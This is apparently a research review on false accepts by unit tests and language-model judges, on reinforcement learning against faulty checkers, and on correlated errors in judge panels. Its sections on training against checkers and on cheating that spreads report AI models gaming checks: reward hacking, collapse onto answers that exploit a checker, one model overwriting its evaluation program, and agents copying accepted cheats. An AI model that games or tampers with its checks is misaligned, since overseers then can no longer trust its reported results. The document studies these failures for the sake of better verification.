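The tests miss a much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna's, but a smaller share of GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be wrong if it makes far fewer errors. As an illustration, suppose that Vicuna is right 10% of the time, GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes. Of 1,000 Vicuna programs, 900 are wrong and about 14 of those pass, along with the 100 correct ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 GPT-4o programs, 100 are wrong and 31 of those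 pass, along with the 900 correct ones, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

A team that upgrades its model without measuring its tests again will underestimate its errors. If it assumes that the tests still accept 1.5% of wrong programs, it will expect about one error in 600 accepted programs, but the true figure in this example is one in 30. The upgrade is still an improvement, but it leaves twenty times as many errors as the team expects. Iyengar therefore advises measuring the check again on the new generator's outputs whenever the generator changes. This takes more work as the generator improves. To collect 100 wrong programs, a team needs about 111 samples from a model that is right 10% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time.

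Other kinds of checks have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. If a check gives a score, adjusting the pass mark can sometimes help. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

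### Hard tasks and late passes

A model might solve a task once in 100 attempts, with tests that accept every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it would write about 100 correct programs and 9,900 wrong ones, and 198 of the wrong ones would pass. Only 34% of the 298 accepted programs would be correct. After 250 attempts, the chance that at least one program is correct (the coverage) would be 92%, but the program that the system releases would still be wrong about two times in three. With the same tests, on a task that the model solves half the time, 98% of accepted programs would be correct.

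Under the scoring that Stroebl and colleagues used, releasing an accepted program for the hard task is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. That might be true of a throwaway script that someone will read before running, but it wouldn't be true of code that handles payments.

When it isn't known in advance which tasks are hard, a program that passes after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early, because repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose that half of a system's tasks are like the hard one above and half are like the easy one. About 5.5% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 64% of those that pass on the tenth, because almost all the easy tasks have already passed by then. For any given task, if attempts are independent, a program that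 passes on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed this effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted an answer, then asked human experts to recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts found 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models doing the same review found far fewer errors, at most 24.4% in the last group.

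The percentages don't apply to code, because the check was different and Rao and colleagues also object to correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The upward trend should still apply, since it requires only a mixture of easy and hard tasks and a check that accepts some wrong outputs. A system can use this trend by recording how many attempts each output took to pass and sending those that passed late to a reviewer.

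Real sets of tasks include some very hard ones. Iyengar pooled the results of 175 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, treating each system as one attempt. Of the 500 issues, 26 were solved by no system, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. The experiment measures only coverage, because the systems had no common check for choosing among their patches. It can't show how many of the rare passing patches were wrong.

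### How many accepted patches are wrong

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested whether SWE-bench Verified's tests would accept a patch known to be incorrect. The original result, which Gupta and Joshi quote, was that they did on 28.5% of the sampled tasks (14 of 49). Rajan lowered the figure to 22.4% in November 2026 because, on three of those tasks, the only supposedly wrong patches that passed were the correct fix. The rate rose to 57.8% when a stronger model searched for wrong patches. If a patch counts as wrong only when it misbehaves on an input that the issue describes, the 22.4% and 57.8% rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

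These figures count the tasks on which a determined search finds a wrong patch that passes the tests. They matter most when a model has an incentive to search, as it does in training that rewards passing the tests. They don't measure how often an agent that is trying to solve the task submits such a patch. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 ordinary submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, all from recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each submission, a language model listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the code might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked. By this standard,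 34.4% of the submissions were wrong.

The table gives the result for each benchmark. The last column is calculated from the published counts, assuming that the audit was right and that every submission that failed the original tests was wrong.

| Benchmark | Submissions correct after the audit | Accepted submissions found wrong | Wrong submissions that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
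| SWE-bench Verified | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 52.9% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 16.5% | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of accepted submissions that are wrong varies sevenfold across the benchmarks, which differ mainly in task difficulty, but the false-accept rate hardly varies. Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the worst results even though their makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. By this calculation, those tests miss errors about as often as tests taken from existing projects, and more of the accepted work is wrong because the models fail more often. The figures for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon are based on only 55 and 28 accepted submissions, respectively.

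Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 of 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models as wrong, or 0.9%, against the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues report. The underlying observations are closer than those figures suggest, because 542 patches in Rajan's audit, or 40%, gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement in the task's instructions. Two language models reviewed those differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review of the 47 by a model confirmed 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

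The two audits covered different submissions, and Rajan calls the count of 12 a lower bound. Even so, their results seem to differ less over what the programs do than over which differences count as errors. No person labelled the cases in Rajan's audit, so it can't establish which differences are errors. A false-accept rate can be no more precise than the specification, which for much software is a few paragraphs of ordinary English.

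### What stronger tests achieve

Better tests catch many of these errors. Yu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for the parts of the program that the reference fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The new suites rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

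At first, the new tests were also too strict. On 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details of the reference fix that a correct patch could reasonably omit. Yu and colleagues found these faults by inspecting every task by hand, then corrected them. OpenAI warns that tests taken from human developers' projects can also be too strict, because they were written to validate one specific change. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

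Rejecting good work is a serious problem only if the system can't try again. Iyengar analysed an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt. Filtering its patches with a language model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

Tests written in advance also miss faults that depend on how a particular program works. Yao and colleagues ran Yu's method on three of their benchmarks, where it caught only 9.9% of the submissions that their own audit had rejected. Auditing every submission is expensive, so they also tried auditing a few per task and running the resulting tests on the rest. This caught 72.4% of the faulty submissions at about 15% of the cost of a full audit. But the full audit confirmed only about half of the rejections made by these tests, mainly because some tests enforced requirements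 that the task had left unclear.

Language models can write such tests easily, but the tests need checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix exposes these mistakes. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used this method and reports stronger tests for 4,909 of 5,351 tasks whose original tests were too loose. Every new suite accepts the correct fix and rejects the unrepaired code, but a suite can do both and still accept a plausible wrong fix.

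All these methods depend on having a correct solution, which benchmarks provide but a developer who asks an agent for a new feature doesn't have. Sometimes another source can supply the expected outputs, such as the old version of a program when the task is to make it faster without changing its results. Otherwise someone has to work out from the requirements what the program should do. False accepts tend to cluster on a few badly tested tasks, so improving those tests first helps most. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in MBPP removed about half of the false accepts.

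### What maintainers reject

Software projects want more from code than correct behaviour. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would accept patches that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

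The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so a single human review also rejects a good deal of acceptable work. To adjust for this, METR divided the approval rate for each model's patches by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

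Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests don't measure. A team that accepts any code that passes its tests will therefore collect code that works but is harder to maintain. Stroebl and colleagues found that the two kinds of fault occur together, since the wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests were also less readable than the correct ones.

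METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no review comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR notes that newer ones might do better. It also expects that better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems.

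## Training a model against its own checker

Developers also use unit tests and other checks to train models. Training changes what the model will produce later, rather than only selecting among its outputs, so a check's error rate measured beforehand may no longer apply. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a check's errors depends less on how often the errors occur than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

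### How the training works

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several answers to the same question, and the check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers like those with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, each answer's push up or down is its advantage:

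advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the check accepts one answer out of four. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the check accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The formula uses the check's verdict, so training reinforces a wrong answer that passes as strongly as a correct one that passes. Retrying alone draws every attempt from the same distribution, so the precision ceiling doesn't change. Training shifts the distribution towards whatever the check accepts, which can raise or lower the ceiling.

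### The index J

The index J is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, or t − f. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive its role in training. A correct answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one an average of f, so J is the average gap between them. Let p again be the share of correct answers and s the share that the check accepts. In the simplest version of their theory,

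speed at which p changes = η × J/√(s(1 − s)) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. No other factor can be negative, so the sign of J decides the direction. Accuracy rises if J is above zero, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is below zero, because wrong answers then pass more often than correct ones. The last factor is zero for a question that the model never answers correctly, so such a question teaches it nothing.

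Rad and colleagues estimate that when J is 0.5, training takes about twice as much computing to reach the same accuracy. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect check, the remaining error eventually shrinks with the square of the training time, so halving it means increasing the total training time by about 40%. If the check rejects some correct answers, the total training time has to double.

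A check that works well as a filter doesn't always work well as a training signal. A strict check that accepts 20% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of correctness by 20, but its J is only 0.19. Iyengar tested lenient language model judges that multiply the odds by less than two but have an average J of 0.42. The formula predicts that a model that is right half the time would learn about 50% faster from these judges than from the strict check. That prediction holds only if the errors don't depend on what the answer contains.

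### How much random error models tolerate

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward on a random 40% of them, which makes J equal to 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% without reversals. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of the problems, which makes J zero, training failed.

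Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why so much noise can do so little harm. Reversing all the rewards for a question exactly reverses the advantages. If 40% of the questions are reversed, those push the model the wrong way while the other 60% push it the right way, so the average push is a fifth of its normal strength but still points in the right direction. In their own experiments on short Python exercises, reversing the rewards for up to 20% of the questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about one point or less, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, however, and a loss of almost three points at 20% is consistent with the data.

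The MATH-500 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lv and colleagues also trained the model by rewarding phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking any answers, and it still peaked at 70.2%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the check being right. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for more than half of the problems, compared with about 4% for a Llama model.

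Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen models still did well on new problems after training on almost completely corrupted answers, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

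How the errors are spread also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual answers or test results, instead of whole questions, lowered scores by three to five points. Lv and colleagues had expected reversals of individual answers to have little effect. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Wrong answer keys are a different problem, because their errors often resemble the model's own. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a data set of supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn despite such errors. At least 16% of the answers were correct. After these were removed, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers.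 Even with several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the model had before this training.

The same study tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%, depending on the model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

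*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that depend on the answer's content by adding faults to a perfect check. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so a program could always measure the true accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with the perfect check and 82.2% when the check accepted a random half of wrong answers. When the check instead accepted every answer containing a certain word, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

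The word belonged to a style of answer in which the model made up a result instead of calculating it. The table uses invented numbers to show how such a style can spread. At first, 5% of the model's answers are in a style that is always wrong and always accepted. The check judges all other answers without error, and a fifth of them are correct. Training then makes the faulty style more common because it earns the full reward every time.

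| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the faulty style | 5% | 95% |
| Answers the check accepts | 24% | 96% |
| Correct answers | 19% | 1% |
| False-accept rate (f) | 6% | 96% |
| J | 0.94 | 0.04 |

An engineer who watched only the pass rate would think the training had succeeded, and the check would have looked excellent in an audit before training. Because the check accepts all correct answers, J never becomes negative, so the theory of random errors predicts steady improvement. The theory fails here because it assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. In the example, one kind of wrong answer always passes, and training can select for it.

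Not every such fault is so destructive. With a different word, which tended to accompany sound reasoning, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once all answers earned the full reward, the check could no longer improve the model. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. Training collapsed when a phrase that went with wrong answers was common at the start. Rare phrases of this kind mostly died out without doing harm.

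A check's initial false-accept rate doesn't predict the model's final accuracy. One faulty check accepted results slightly above or below the true one, and another accepted only those on one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower final accuracy, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimates. The result also depends on the model. A model already trained to follow instructions never used the damaging word, so the fault didn't harm it.

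False rejections did much less damage in these experiments. Even when the check rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic.

Faults that nobody planted can also ruin training. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language model judge until 94% of its outputs were the same stock phrase and contained no answer. In a study of another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed. A model that could overwrite the program that evaluated it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

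Training a model against unit tests with gaps doesn't always lead to collapse. In one study, the tests were known to accept wrong programs even before training. Training against them raised the model's training score by 8.4 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently found no gap that it could exploit repeatedly. A developer therefore needs to know how many wrong outputs a check accepts, which ones they are, and whether the model is likely to produce them.

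### A check that weakens as the model improves

A check can become less useful even if the model never learns to exploit a particular fault. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier example, in which Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch because they tend to carry an early error through an otherwise consistent argument, whereas weak models often contradict themselves in ways a judge can notice.

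J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a check catches, so its upper limit here fell from 0.68 to 0.17. If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers from both models, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Training would then slow down just as the model became good, according to the theory of random errors.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline during training as a hypothesis for most checks. Gupta and Joshi also report two cases in which researchers measured a decline during training. In the first, a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In the second, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria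 that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to use a trusted check for part of the training. In the arithmetic experiments, using the perfect check in every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it in every second step, which is expensive if the developer has to pay an expert for each check. In most cases, the model continued to trigger the fault even as it learned to give correct answers. If the developer later used the same faulty check to screen the model's answers, the check would accept nearly all of them, right or wrong.

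Replacing the check with a better one has brought modest gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a combination of fixed rules and a language model that added 2.3 points of accuracy but increased training time by 25.7%. Another checker, far more accurate than the rule-based one it replaced, added only 0.8 points. The choice of checker matters more when the first one is very weak. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.900 from running the tests.

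A developer can also train a judge to resist the inputs that fool it. In one study in the survey, this cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judges. But a new search found other inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

If the error rates are known, the training program can correct for them mathematically. This works for some random errors and false rejections, but Zhu and Kang found that it did not help with wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates. Removing loopholes from an agent's environment looks more promising. In one benchmark, this cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without reducing task success, though each environment needs its own repairs.

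A sound check accepts only outputs that meet its specification, so a model trained against it would have no false accepts to exploit. But the specification can still be wrong, and AI systems have found bugs in a proof checker. For checks that aren't sound, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model and few trained one with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

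### Cheating that spreads without training

A check's verdicts can also change behaviour without changing the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the check. Each programming task included a faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

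Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% still cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

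Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record cheated anyway. The reviewer would probably have stopped most of these cheats too. At the same approval rate, only about 0.2% of the agents' submissions would have been accepted cheats. The larger problem would be wasted work, because the system would have had to discard what a third of the agents produced. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

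In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating carried over to a new task within the same conversation, but the effect almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

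Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no correct program could pass the tests. The rates therefore show how cheating spreads under those conditions, not how often it starts in ordinary work. A warning helped much more if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that warnings can reach the team first.

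## Panels of language models as judges

Unit tests, hidden or visible, only work on outputs that a computer can run. For summaries, advice and most answers to questions, builders often use a second language model as the judge. A single judge misses many errors. The eight judges that Iyengar tested accepted, on average, about half of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. An obvious remedy is to have several models vote, preferably models from different companies, so that each can catch errors the others miss.

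### The jury theorem

The mathematical basis for this hope is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. When each juror is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a jury of three and 98.0% of the time in a jury of nine. If the jurors are instead wrong more often than right, a larger jury is less accurate.

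Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper from August 2026, build a retry system on this idea. A generator proposes an output and n copies of a checking model vote on it. The copies are identical, but they sample at a temperature above zero, so their verdicts vary. If at least k copies approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator tries again. When each copy approves a wrong output with probability f, the panel's false-accept rate is

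F = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. Putting t in place of f gives the panel's true-accept rate, T. The panel then works like any other check, with a precision ceiling that depends on F and T.

In Watts and Sokol's first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, the model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong. In the second test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials without checkers, and in 3.2% of 1,000 released replies with them. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the failure rates they predicted from the formula, 15.5% and 2.2%, match a threshold of three. With a threshold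 of four, the formula gives about 4% and 0.4%.

The same formula suggests that the mathematics system could reach one failure in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. That estimate assumes all wrong answers are equally convincing. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, the estimate rose to 109 times. Both figures are extrapolated from a small sample of answers to one problem. A sample that small would probably not include a convincing error that the model makes once in 1,000 attempts.

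Such an error matters because, in their proof, the failure rate falls exponentially with cost only if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. Suppose 1% of outputs are one particular wrong answer, which the checkers approve 95% of the time, while they approve good answers 90% of the time. If the system requires 100 approvals out of 100, good answers survive much less often than the wrong one, and nearly 70% of the released answers are wrong. With a low threshold, almost everything passes and the error rate stays at 1%. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible outputs.

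### Two judges with similar weaknesses

Using different models as judges should make it less likely that one wrong answer convinces them all. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their errors, a number r that is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. If each of two judges wrongly accepts a share f of wrong outputs, the share that both accept is

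f² + r × f(1 − f).

If each judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs (f = 10%), two independent judges both accept 1% of them. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, close to the average in one study of nine judges, both accept 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or 4.5%. When the first judge accepts a wrong output, the second also accepts it 45% of the time instead of 10%.

The table shows the effect on a generator that is right 20% of the time, assuming that each judge accepts 95% of correct outputs, the system releases only outputs that both judges accept, and the same correlation applies to correct outputs.

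| Check | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 95% | 70.4% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.39 | 4.5% | 92.1% | 83.6% |
| Two independent judges | 1% | 90.3% | 95.8% |

The second judge still helps, cutting the share of released answers that are wrong from about 30% to 16%. But a builder who assumed that the judges err independently would expect 4%.

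### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

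Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether an angle was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

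Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years, often for claims Knight and Leveson had not made. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two stress that they rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting did help in their data. Three-version systems with majority voting failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the average rate for a single version. But the published counts imply that the rate would have been only about 0.0001% if the versions had failed independently, so the systems failed nearly 40 times as often as independence predicts. A NASA-led study of 20 other programs also rejected independence.

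Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program accounts for most of the expected figure, so the ratio understates how strongly the other programs' failures were correlated. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined programs from different agent systems.

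Most of these programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form an obtuse triangle. If two programs in a group of three make this mistake, they outvote the third.

Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the few very bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. No program from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better than voting, but nobody could have known that from the 200 tests.

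### Nine judges and two effective votes

Language models that judge text also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three data sets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and took the most common human label as correct. The study also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

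To measure how much information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. For n judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r,

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

A panel of n judges gives n effective votes if the judges err independently, but only one if they always err together. In the main data set, the average correlation between judges' errors, r, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would bring the total closer to a limit of 1/r, or about 2.6. Five of the judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22.

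The number of effective votes describes how precise an average of the votes is, but it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority. Kohli therefore also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, accounting for people finding some items harder than others.

| Data set | Effective votes | Accuracy if independent | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
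| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (same task, other texts) | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge takes labelled data. On the main task the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. Even so, removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

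All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the same individual error rates would make about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts wrong, far below the 9.1% that Kohli measured.

Using models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. The three most correlated pairs each combined two companies' models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, apparently because reasoning led the models to the same mistakes.

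Some of this correlation may come from disputed labels. On the 51 main items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer, and on 22 of those items no label had a majority. When all nine judges agree on a defensible minority reading, their agreement is counted as nine simultaneous errors. Kohli partly answers this objection by looking at the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on those items, still far from nine. RewardBench, which has less ambiguous labels, gave the lowest number of effective votes of all.

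The simulation also accounts only for how difficult items are for people, so items that are easy for people but hard for every model would still look like unexplained correlation. This limits what the simulation can show about the cause, but it makes no difference to someone using the panel, because an error that all nine judges miss gets through either way. More seriously, the judges date from 2024 and 2025, and every task was a choice between fixed labels. Correlations could be lower for newer models, or for work such as code review in which a judge can point to a specific fault.

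### When more judges lower precision

A panel of correlated judges can be worse than one judge, and Iyengar gives the exact condition. Each answer has an approval rate, the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority vote among many judges pushes these rates toward 0% or 100%. An answer that 75% of judges would accept passes almost every time, and one that 25% would accept almost never does. Whether the panel does better than one judge depends on how many correct and wrong answers have approval rates above and below 50%.

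Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k judges. The precision ceiling is lower with k judges than with one exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies wrong acceptances by more than it multiplies right ones.

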